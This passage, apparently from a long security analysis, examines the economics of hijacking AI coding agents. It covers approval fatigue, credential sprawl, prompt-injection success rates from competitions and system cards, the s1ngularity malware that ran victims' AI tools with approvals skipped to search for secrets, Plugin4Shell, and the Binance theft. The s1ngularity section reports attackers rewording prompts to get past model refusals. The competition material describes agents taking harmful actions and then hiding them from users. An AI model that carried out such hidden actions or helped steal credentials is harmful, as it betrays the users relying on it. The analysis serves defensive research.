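The rule is reasonable for deciding whom to pay, but it means that breaking a security boundary counts as a vulnerability only if the product promised that boundary. An agent that runs every command without asking could therefore have fewer CVEs than a competitor with a sandbox and an approval list, while being much easier to exploit. Comparing agents by their CVE counts can be misleading for this reason.

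It is also unclear what a user agrees to by trusting a project. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* criticizes several coding agents for asking about a project once and then continuing to trust it after its contents change. A malicious change made later could therefore take effect without a new approval. Mindgard wants trust to apply only to the content the user approved, and wants agents to ask again whenever something that can run has changed. Users would then see more of the prompts that Android's designers had tried to reduce.

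Even that wouldn't settle the case of the bug report. The developer wrote the project and has good reason to trust it, but the stranger's report isn't part of the project and arrived after any approval. Cursor's list of things that customers choose to bring in includes "external content", so the company could answer that the developer chose to let the agent read the report. That is true, but the developer did so because the agent is there to fix reported bugs.

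## What a hijacked agent can reach and who does the searching

Hijacking a coding agent doesn't by itself earn an attacker anything. The running example assumed that each success was worth $100, but the real figure depends on what the agent can reach and on somebody working out which of it is worth taking. Working that out used to need a person, but AI can now do part of it. In one large attack, the criminals used their victims' own AI tools to search for things worth taking.

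### How often people say yes

When a coding agent asks permission before each step, its user is the last check on what it does. Claude Code users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they were careless, since most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

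Many users have also told the agent to ask less often. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every command and another 43% who let the agent run any code it writes in a common programming language, which permits nearly as much. (The post doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules.) A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

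Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames "approval fatigue", the same inattention to frequent prompts that worried Android's designers. To measure the effect, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the testers didn't know that. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check by a second model blocked 89% of the same commands.

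Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had a reason to want people to look bad at spotting dangerous commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. On the other hand, they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own machines, they would still approve more than half.

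The figures describe the first half of 2026 better than the end of it, because since 14 August new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started with the automatic check on. While the check is on, users' broadest rules have no effect. Users who had already set a different default keep it. With either default, the agent is often in use: Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

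### The keys on a developer's machine

The best data on how many credentials developers keep within reach comes from a criminal attack. In late November 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install from a source they trust. The malware published the credentials it stole, and GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analyzed them.

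GitGuardian (2026) counted 33,185 different credentials from 6,943 machines. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports that 44% of the machines had more than ten credentials and 5% had more than 100. These per-machine counts must include many repeats, because the chart behind them implies a total of at least 125,000, nearly four times the number of different credentials. Part of the gap arises because each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine (The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker gains nothing from the extra copies, but the owner has to find and remove them all.

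Most of the keys were also useless. At least 3,760 still worked when GitGuardian tested them, about one for every two machines. The true number is probably higher, because many kinds of credential have no automatic test. GitHub tokens were the most common type among those that worked. The machines aren't a random sample, since each had run the malware, and 59% were build servers rather than personal computers.

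Using agents often means storing more keys. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking language models to tools and data, and each service usually requires a key. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in MCP settings files that people had made public on GitHub, of which 2,117 worked. It attributes much of the problem to popular setup guides, which often recommend writing the key directly into the file. Developers who follow that advice leave another key exposed each time they connect their agent to a new service.

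About 28% of the credential leaks that GitGuardian tracks happened entirely outside code projects, in places like workplace chat and ticketing systems, where people paste passwords for colleagues who need them quickly. These leaks were more likely to be critical. An agent connected to a company's chat may be able to read years of messages like these.

An attacker doesn't have to hurry to use the credentials they find. GitGuardian retested publicly leaked credentials that had worked in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026.

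### How one developer's key opens other people's systems

In many companies, a token for a code hosting site can open a route to the systems that customers use, as well as to the source code. A build server automatically fetches the code, tests it and puts it into service. To do that, it needs permission to change the live systems, and it follows instructions stored in the project. Someone who can change the project may therefore be able to use the build server's permissions, which makes the server another confused deputy.

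The private code is often valuable in itself. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of companies' internal projects, compared with 5.6% of public ones. People seem to be less careful with code they think outsiders can't see. So one stolen token can lead to more credentials, some of which give access to other systems.

A developer who publishes software has a way into the machines of everyone who installs it. In May 2026, an attacker exploited this at Nx, a popular tool for managing large software projects. Hsu's *Postmortem* (2026), the project's own account, reports that a contributor installed a third-party component that attackers had tampered with. The malware took the contributor's GitHub token and was using it within 74 seconds. A week later, the attacker used the contributor's identity to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for code editors.

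A maintainer got a routine email about an unexpected release and removed the add-on from Microsoft's marketplace about 17 minutes after it appeared. It stayed up for about 36 minutes on a second marketplace, which doesn't send such emails. Microsoft counted 28 installations, but Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. Nx was still trying to reconcile the two numbers when it published its account.

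One of those machines belonged to a GitHub employee. The add-on updated itself there during the short time it was available, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), and the intruders then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal projects. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) also traces the breach to the add-on. GitHub assessed that customers' projects weren't affected.

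Sophos (2026), a security company, notes that the intruders reportedly offered to sell the stolen code for $50,000 or more. This is only an asking price, but it is a rare public clue to G, the attacker's gain from a success. It works out to about $13 per stolen project, or about $8 for each of 6,000 activations, though all of it would come from one machine. The intruders may have made money from the other machines too, but an average gain of $100 can easily come from one very valuable machine among many worthless ones, and somebody has to find it.

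### What it costs to look

In the running example, the cheap attack succeeds against 20 of 10,000 targets and makes a profit of $900. That figure doesn't include the cost of searching the 20 victims' files. If a person needs an hour for each victim and costs the attacker $50 an hour, the search costs $1,000 and the $900 profit becomes a $100 loss. The attacker can't skip the machines with nothing valuable on them, because the only way to identify them is to search them.

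Human labour spent searching a machine is less of a burden than labour spent picking targets, because the attacker pays for it only after a success. If one attempt in 500 succeeds, each dollar spent on searching a machine adds a fifth of a cent to the average cost of an attempt. Human hours are still expensive enough to matter. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* describes the shortage of skilled people as what limited attackers to valuable targets or generic attacks for more than a decade.

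In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues compared a language model with a conventional tool at finding passwords in email. They used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The conventional tool, of the kind companies use to stop confidential data from leaking, searched the whole collection for $1.50. It found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. The language model found more than 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were passwords. Searching the collection with the cheapest suitable models cost roughly $60 to $100.

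The conventional tool costs half a cent per password, while the model costs 10 to 17 cents. But the first 300 passwords were available for $1.50 anyway, so an attacker deciding whether to use the model should weigh its extra cost against the value of the extra passwords. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is the better choice if a password is worth more than $0.40. (Their rounded figures give a slightly lower break-even, about 20 to 33 cents.) They also assume that a person discards the false alarms at no cost, which makes the conventional tool look cheaper than it is. For credit card numbers, the break-even was $4.48.

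Forty cents is more than twice Herley's old market price for control of an entire computer, which was at most 18 cents. Many passwords are worth nothing, because the account is closed or the bank requires a second proof of identity. The researchers also warn against reading much into the exact numbers, because the emails are more than 20 years old and people now share passwords by email far less.

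Searching the mailboxes of 150 people cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per mailbox. At that rate, the attacker in the example would pay at most about $13 to search the mailboxes from all 20 successes, instead of $1,000 for a human reader.

### Things a conventional tool misses

Passwords and card numbers are the easy things to find, because they have recognizable formats. But the conventional tool did much worse when the text didn't look the way its designers expected. Carlini and colleagues had a sample of the emails translated into ten languages. The tool did about as well as before in French, German, Russian and Spanish, but found only 21 passwords each in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. The language model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages.

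Conventional tools also did poorly on scanned pages. The researchers searched for Social Security numbers in 83,741 scanned pages that the US government had released about the Kennedy assassination. A language model reported 767, of which 708 were right. A standard program for turning images into text transcribed 369 of the 767 correctly, and the conventional search tool then recognised only 142 of those. Some of the numbers were handwritten.

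In the experiment closest to what a human blackmailer would do, a model read each employee's emails and described the people that employee wrote to. It correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. A keyword search would not reliably find this, because the evidence was in how he wrote to two different women. Only one of the models could do this dependably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. Even at $3,000, the cost would be $20 per mailbox, 30 to 50 times that of the password search.

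Some searches were far from profitable. The researchers had a model look through a million random images from the web for sensitive financial documents, at about one cent per image. It flagged 210, but only 12 were sensitive financial documents, so each cost more than $800 to find. An attacker inside somebody's computer would expect to do better than one searching random web images. When the researchers tried 540 photos from one researcher's phone, the models found relatives' dates of birth and some medical information from a scanned invoice.

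These prices are out of date, because the models are from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers expected costs to keep falling. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models, already found passwords better than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. The break-even point is roughly proportional to the model's price, so cutting that price by a little more than half would lower the break-even point from $0.40 to below even Herley's price for a compromised machine. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since.

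Models have also become more capable. In 2025, finding the affair took the best available model and a lot of money. By August 2026, Anthropic was describing Claude Opus 5 as practical to leave running for hours on large tasks. Reading a few thousand emails to answer a question is a small task by that standard.

### When malware asked the victims' AI tools to search

An attacker can avoid paying for the model by using someone else's account. Attackers who targeted Nx in August 2025, nine months before the incident with its add-on, tried this. The attack became known as s1ngularity, after the name the malware gave to the places where it stored the stolen data.

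The attack started with a flaw in the project's automated checks. As Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* (2025), an outsider could open a pull request that made the checks run the outsider's commands. The attackers used this to steal the token Nx used to publish its software on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 26 August they published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours. People install Nx about six million times a week.

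The malware ran as soon as someone installed one of these packages. It collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other credentials by itself. Then it checked whether the victim had a command-line AI tool from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If so, it started the tool in a mode meant to skip the usual approvals and prompted it to list files that might be valuable. It uploaded everything to a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account, so the attackers didn't need their own server to receive it.

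Unlike the stranger's bug report, the malware was already running with the user's permissions, so it didn't need the AI tool to gain access. The attackers were already on the other side of the airtight hatchway, in Raymond Chen's terms, and wanted the tool to do work for them.

The security companies Wiz and GitGuardian studied the stolen data. GitHub soon deleted most of the projects that held it, but GitGuardian could still see the deleted files through its monitoring. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and GitGuardian (2025) give different counts because they used different samples.

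| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims whose credentials leaked | More than 1,700 users | 1,079 systems |
| Different credentials leaked at first | More than 2,000, verified | 2,349, about half still working |
| Victims with an AI tool installed | About 50% | 33% |
| How often the AI search worked | Under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 systems (26%) |
| Private projects made public afterwards | More than 6,700 | 10,767 |

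GitGuardian and Wiz agree that the AI search failed about three times in four. GitGuardian counted a success when the tool wrote the list of files, and suggested that many of the tools had refused, some of them saying they wouldn't help collect credentials. Wiz's more detailed breakdown shows that there were other causes too. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and Google's Gemini refused less often. But almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the tool, by default, could only look inside the folder it was working in. Other tools weren't set up properly or had no credit left. Many followed the malware's instructions but searched only Nx's own folder, and listed the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

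Wiz found that the attackers used three versions of their request during those four hours, and that the models refused one noticeably more often than the others. So the attackers were still learning how to word the request while using it on live victims, and one of their attempted improvements made refusals more common.

### Who paid, and what they got

The victims paid for the computing. The malware ran their own tools, which were already signed in to their accounts, and Wiz's mention of credit problems with Claude suggests that at least some of the searches were charged to the victims. Nobody has published a total, but it can't have been large. The most expensive password search cost 67 cents per mailbox, and at that rate searching all 366 of GitGuardian's systems would have cost about $245. The jobs aren't the same, so this is only a rough estimate, but criminals who could compromise software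 with six million weekly installs could presumably have paid that much themselves.

The attackers may have had other reasons to use the victim's tool. Wiz thinks AI made the malware more flexible and possibly harder for security software to recognise, but less reliable. An attacker who uses the victim's account also doesn't need one of their own, which an AI company might notice and close.

The search itself found very little. The roughly 20,000 stolen files that Wiz examined contained fewer than 100 different working credentials, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. The attackers also targeted cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz saw no sign that they got anything from them. The ordinary part of the malware accounted for nearly all of the more than 2,000 credentials that leaked.

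Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the projects containing them. On 28 August the attackers began using them to make the victims' private projects public. GitGuardian found another 82,901 credentials in those projects, of which 11,168 worked. This was roughly ten times as many working credentials as the first round had exposed, and the attackers exposed them without compromising any more computers. GitHub had cancelled most of the stolen tokens by 30 August, after which about 5% still worked.

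At one company, the theft of a single developer's token led to intruders gaining administrator access to its cloud service. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an employee opened a code editor with an Nx add-on, which fetched an update containing the malware. Two days later, intruders were using the stolen token to explore the company's private projects, and they found the credentials of an account that its automated systems used. The company had set up its cloud service to trust those systems so that they could deploy new code. It had also given them more power than they needed, including the power to create new administrators, which the intruders used to make themselves an administrator.

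The attackers went from a developer's token to full control of the company's cloud account in less than 72 hours. They copied stored files, shut down live servers and databases, and made the company's internal projects public. The company noticed on the third day and quickly removed them. Like Capital One, it had granted excessive permissions that an intruder could reach from much more limited initial access.

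It is unclear what the intruders gained. Google doesn't mention a ransom, and destroying someone's servers doesn't make money by itself. The intruders also published the stolen tokens on GitHub, where anyone watching that day could have copied them, and that kind of competition lowers G.

### Whether an ordinary script would do

The Nx attack is good evidence for the view that the AI part is a distraction. A script found thousands of credentials, and AI tools found fewer than 100 more. Scripts can find credentials easily because the programs that use them have to find them too, so credentials tend to be in standard places and have a recognisable form. The Enron emails are similar evidence, since the conventional tool found half of the passwords for only $1.50.

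Attackers have kept writing scripts since then. The malware that stole the Nx contributor's token in May 2026 acted too quickly to have done much reading, and Hsu's account of the malicious add-on describes it collecting credentials from common locations but doesn't mention any AI search. In August 2026 another member of the Shai-Hulud family got into more than 1,300 versions of packages on npm, which together have two billion downloads a month, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026). GitGuardian (2026) counted 469 places where the malware looked for credentials. Writing such a list is tedious, but it only has to be done once and the same list can be used on every victim.

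The objection is therefore right about common credentials. Searching for them already took little effort, and an attacker who can run a program on the victim's machine gains little by using a language model.

The Nx figures are weaker evidence of how well AI can search than they seem, because the script had already taken the obvious credentials and the AI tools were searching what was left. "Fewer than 100" is therefore a fair measure of what the tools added rather than of what they could have found alone. Most of the tools also failed before doing much searching, because of a refusal, a missing setting or an empty account balance. Models have improved since August 2025, although better models may also be better at recognising that they are helping a thief.

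A script also can't find things that have no standard place or form. It can copy 3,800 internal projects, but it can't identify the ones a competitor would pay for. Finding a password pasted into a chat message, a scanned contract or evidence of an affair requires reading. Only criminals who studied their victims closely used to profit from such material, and the ability to read with little effort matters much more for finding it than for finding tokens.

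The objection also assumes that the attacker has a script running on the victim's machine. The stranger who filed the bug report has only some text, which the developer's agent may or may not act on, and the agent is the only thing on that laptop that can search on the stranger's behalf. If a script can find a GitHub token in seconds, so can an agent that already uses that token for its work. The token may be worth more than everything else on the machine.

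## How often an attempt succeeds and how many targets it reaches

The stranger who files the bug report can't know whether the developer's agent will follow it. The running example used an invented chance of one in 500. Researchers have measured real success rates, which vary widely even for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports rates from zero to 57% across tests with different attackers, agent jobs and safeguards.

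The number of targets, N, can be large because many people use the same few agents. A text that misleads one person's agent may also mislead thousands of others.

### 272,000 attempts in three weeks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

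Each contestant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment on code, that the agent would read during a task. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a particular harmful action and then gave its user a final message with no sign that anything was wrong. Contestants could see the agent's response, change their text and try again. Attacks succeeded less often against coding agents (2.5%) than against agents using other kinds of tools (4.8%) or operating a computer through its screen (3.1%).

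Unlike a stranger filing a bug report, the contestants could read the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are to a single piece of text.

But the official success rates count only attacks that stay hidden from the user, which lowers them. Counting every attempt in which the model took the harmful action, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 16%, nearly twice its official rate. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it was 1% to 3%. These higher figures are the relevant ones for an attacker who can use a stolen token within seconds, and so may not care what the user reads afterwards.

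All 13 models are now old, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off. Newer figures come mainly from the companies that make the models.

### Five tests of one model

In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of Fable 5.1 against several kinds of attacker. The safeguards in the last column scan what the agent reads for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also check the agent's actions.

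| Test | Attempts per scenario | How the attacker prepared | Success rate without these safeguards | Success rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 | Reused attacks from competitions | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 200 | Trained on the same 40 scenarios, against earlier models | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 | Trained for longer on those scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
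| Operating a computer | 200 | Trained on the same 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 10 | Reused attacks written against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |

In the benchmark, the chance that at least one attack worked against Anthropic's model rose to 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, the best model from another company reached 9.2%, and most of the other companies' models were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic chose what to publish, which could favor its own model, but Gray Swan ran the benchmark and the gap is large. An attacker's success rate therefore depends a great deal on which product the victim uses.

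How often an attack succeeds also depends on the safeguards around the model. Fable 5.1 has a filter for dangerous hacking requests, which hands some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack happened on a request that Opus 4.8 handled, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter had probably passed the more suspicious-looking requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted those equally well. Still, the filter seems to have made these attacks more likely to succeed while guarding against a different danger, and Anthropic writes that it is working on how its filters interact.

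More capable models aren't reliably harder to hijack. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 19% against Claude Sonnet 5. Both models used extended reasoning without the extra safeguards. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to hijacking, and that link could easily have been due to chance.

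### Falling rates and new attacks

Attack success rates are nonetheless falling. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack from Gray Swan worked on that model 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Opus 4.5 was new in late 2025 and was the most resistant of the models compared at the time. Fable 5.1's 0.1% is far lower, although the two tests used different attacks.

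Agents that operate a computer through its screen have also become better at resisting attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In a similar test of Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded at least once in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%.

A low score can also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 withstood attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, and that an attacker given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% chance of success. In later tests published with Fable 5.1, the chance for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its results, which probably explains much of the rise. In Anthropic's new browser test, attacks worked on Opus 5 in seven of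 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them.

Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test.

### A hundred tries

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and one attempt's result doesn't affect another's. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one works is therefore:

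**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If p is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The attacker will average one success per 100 attempts, but some series of 100 will produce two or three and others none.

If each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance. A thousand bug reports is a lot to send to one developer, but an attacker can send one each to a thousand developers. Dziemian and colleagues note that agents in everyday use may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a low success rate can matter.

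However, the formula fits the published tests badly.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if attempts were independent | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, older coding attacker, with safeguards | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40 scenarios) |
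| Opus 5, older coding attacker, with safeguards | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% (11 of 40 scenarios) |

(The 63% for Opus 4.5 matches the result of the earlier calculation only by coincidence.)

Real attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts because the average success rate combines situations that are easy for the attacker with others that are nearly hopeless. In an extreme case, one agent in 100 would always obey the attacker and the other 99 never would. The average success rate would be 1%, but making 100 attempts on one randomly chosen agent would still give the attacker only a 1% chance of success. The attacker would do better to try 100 different agents.

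Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that when malicious programs spread automatically, their attempts on a given target typically all fail or all succeed. Each copy does the same thing, so a defence that stops one copy stops the rest. Lohn studies what would happen if AI let attackers make every attempt different, which would bring their results closer to what the formula gives.

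Whether an attack succeeds still depends partly on chance. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already worked, many failed against the same model, though at least half worked again on the more resistant model families. An agent that resists a text once may follow it on a later attempt, but the attacker can't rely on this.

### When everyone uses the same agent

In the running example, the attacker targets 10,000 people and makes an average profit of $900. If those people's agents respond to the text independently, the number of successes varies, but the attacker makes money about 98% of the time.

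Now suppose that all 10,000 people use the same product and that the text works on either everyone or no one. The average profit is still $900, but in 499 campaigns out of 500 the attacker loses the $1,100 spent on attempts and fixed costs. The other campaign brings in $1 million. A criminal with little money would probably go broke before a campaign succeeded, like Herley's attacker who spent $20 an attempt.

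An attacker can buy the same product the victims use, test texts on it privately, and contact victims only after finding one that works. The low success rate then mainly adds to the attack's fixed cost. If one text in 500 works and each costs a cent to test, the attacker spends about $5 on average to find a working one. A low success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring when many people use the same product, because one working text can be used against all of them.

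In the competition, the prizes came to less than $5 per working attack, but a real attacker's search would cost more. The contestants knew exactly what situation their text had to work in, and some may have put in far more time than the prizes paid for. A real attacker needs ideas as well as computing time, and the AI company may notice the tests and close the account. A text that works on the attacker's own copy may also fail on a victim's project.

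An attack that works on one model can also work on others, so using different models only partly limits how many targets it reaches. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. But none of the tested attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can mislead the most resistant model therefore has a good chance of misleading the others.

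One contestant wrote 63 successful attacks that differed only slightly from each other. Between them, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks like these combine Herley's small pools of victims into larger ones.

Shared products also help defenders, because a company that learns of an attack can change its filters or release an update for all its customers. A text that worked on all of them may then stop working the same day.

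### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, researchers disclosed a plugin flaw that the makers of four competing coding agents had all failed to prevent. Plugins are add-ons that give an agent extra abilities, and plugin marketplaces try to protect users by tying each one to a reviewed version.

The security company Air Security published the flaw on 17 September and called it Plugin4Shell. Anyone who controlled a plugin's source project could replace the reviewed code with malicious code, without the victim clicking anything. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the flaw affected the four most widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini command-line tool.

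Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their products by 21 September. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix for Copilot by then. Google decided not to fix its tool because it was retiring the product, so anyone who kept using it would remain exposed.

Unlike a malicious bug report, Plugin4Shell didn't require the attacker to persuade a model. The chance of success was probably close to one against anyone who had the attacker's plugin and an unpatched agent. The limit was N, the number of targets, because the attacker needed control of a plugin that people had installed, and even a popular plugin reaches only some of an agent's users.

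Until the fixes came out, switching between the four agents would not have protected a user. Afterwards, protection depended on which agent a person used and whether they had updated it, so the fixes split one large group of potential victims into smaller ones.

### What goes wrong for a real attacker

In most of these tests, the agent was certain to encounter the attacker's text. Anthropic selected its browser scenarios to ensure this. Outside a test, a developer who receives a bug report containing such text may fix the bug by hand or ignore the report, and even an agent working on the project may never open the report.

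These uncertainties multiply. Suppose one developer in five has an agent read the report, and half of those agents have access that is useful to the attacker. If the attack works on 1% of the agents with that access, it works on 0.1% of the developers who receive the report. The attacker then needs to reach about 1,000 developers for a 63% chance of at least one success. At a cent each, 1,000 reports cost $10, but if a person spends ten minutes writing each one, they take about four weeks of full-time work.

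The competition also placed each agent in a fixed situation, whereas real users have their own tools, accounts and permission settings. For example, a sandbox may block the connection when a hijacked agent tries to send a file somewhere. Anthropic warns that real attackers usually don't know the setup they are attacking, and that each repeated attempt makes detection more likely.

Detection can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the defender has a 5% chance of noticing it, and the defender stops the attacker after noticing one. The attacker's overall chance of success is then at most about 17%, however many attempts they planned. Without detection, it would be 63% after 100 attempts and would keep rising with further attempts.

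Lohn considers a case that is harder for defenders, in which attackers learn from their failures and each defence stays broken once beaten. In his example, a target has 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that at least one gets through undetected is less than 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% cuts that chance to roughly one in 100 million.

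These figures depend on the defences failing independently and on somebody repairing them after each detection. A coding agent may not have 15 separate defences, and a malicious request that looks like ordinary work could get past several at once. But Lohn leaves out that a repair prompted by one attacker can also stop others, which favours defenders. Agents that share a product benefit directly, because one suspicious developer who reports a malicious text may end the campaign against the product's other users.

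Some of the tests were also harder for attackers than real attacks would be. In the competition, the attacker had one piece of text and the agent had one turn to act on it. A real attacker who files a bug report can answer the agent's questions or add a comment the next day. Dziemian and colleagues didn't study attacks that develop over several turns, so the competition's results don't set an upper bound for them.

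### What success rates leave out about profit

The tests measure how often attacks succeed, but an attacker cares how much each success is worth. One scenario in the competition had the agent mark an important email as read so that its user would miss a deadline, which would earn most criminals nothing. Dziemian and colleagues also describe an agent adding a hidden way into a program when its user had asked it to fix a bug, which might be worth a great deal. An attack that works 5% of the time and brings in $1 earns less per attempt, on average, than one that works 0.1% of the time and brings in $100.

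Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. An attacker might therefore make very little from them, although a model that fails in these scenarios may also fail when something valuable is at risk.

The success rates also leave out the attacker's costs. The stronger coding attacker did so well partly because Gray Swan had trained it for longer on the same 40 scenarios it later faced. A criminal would have to pay for similar preparation without knowing the victims' situations, and might have to pay again after each update. If that preparation costs $100,000, even a 57% success rate against 1,000 victims worth $100 each would bring in only $57,000.

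A measured success rate of zero doesn't rule out a low true rate. With all the safeguards on, none of the 1,100 browser attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. This is a good result, but an attack with the running example's success rate of one in 500 would still have about an 11% chance of failing 1,100 times in a row.

In the running example, even one success in 10,000 would cover the cost of the attempts. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than that, a tester would need to see about 30,000 independent attempts fail in a row. Repeated attempts on the same 110 scenarios are not independent, so the tester would also need many more scenarios. Tests of this size can show that a safeguard stops most attacks, but they are too small to rule out a profitable attack when attempts are this cheap.

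## What attackers have done so far

Unlike a researcher testing an agent, a criminal has to find a target, get something valuable from it and avoid arrest. Since mid-2025, other people's AI tools have been involved in several real attacks, including what may be the largest financial theft ever. Each attack can be assessed by what access the AI provided, whether the attack would have worked without it, and what the attacker gained.

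### $6.3 billion from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea rejected the claim, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published under the title *Binance*.

Binance published its account of the theft on 3 November, and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes much of it. Binance refers to the three employees involved as Engineers A, B and C. Engineers A and C worked on its wallets, the software that stores and moves cryptocurrency.

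The attack began in June, when Engineer A clicked a search ad and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the attackers had learned what Engineer A's job was and who else was on the team.

In September they went after Engineer B, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director wrote to B through a genuine recruitment site. A fictitious HR representative held the first interview and, to build trust, shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. Near the end of the second interview, B was told to download an "assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malware that ran during setup, and B's security software missed it. B also had a video call with the company's supposed chief executive, according to *Binance says a fake job interview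 led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of Engineers A and C. On A's computer they found a credential that let them deploy new software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they logged on to C's computer, used A's credential and started a program that transferred funds from Binance's wallets to them.

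The attackers took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes. They then took Bitcoin and other currencies. An internal alert prompted an investigation and Binance moved to suspend withdrawals, but the attackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first transfer.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted on 30 October, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys, the secrets that authorise transfers. The thieves apparently didn't need the keys, because they got a service that was allowed to authorise transfers to do it for them, making it another confused deputy.

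### What the AI tool did

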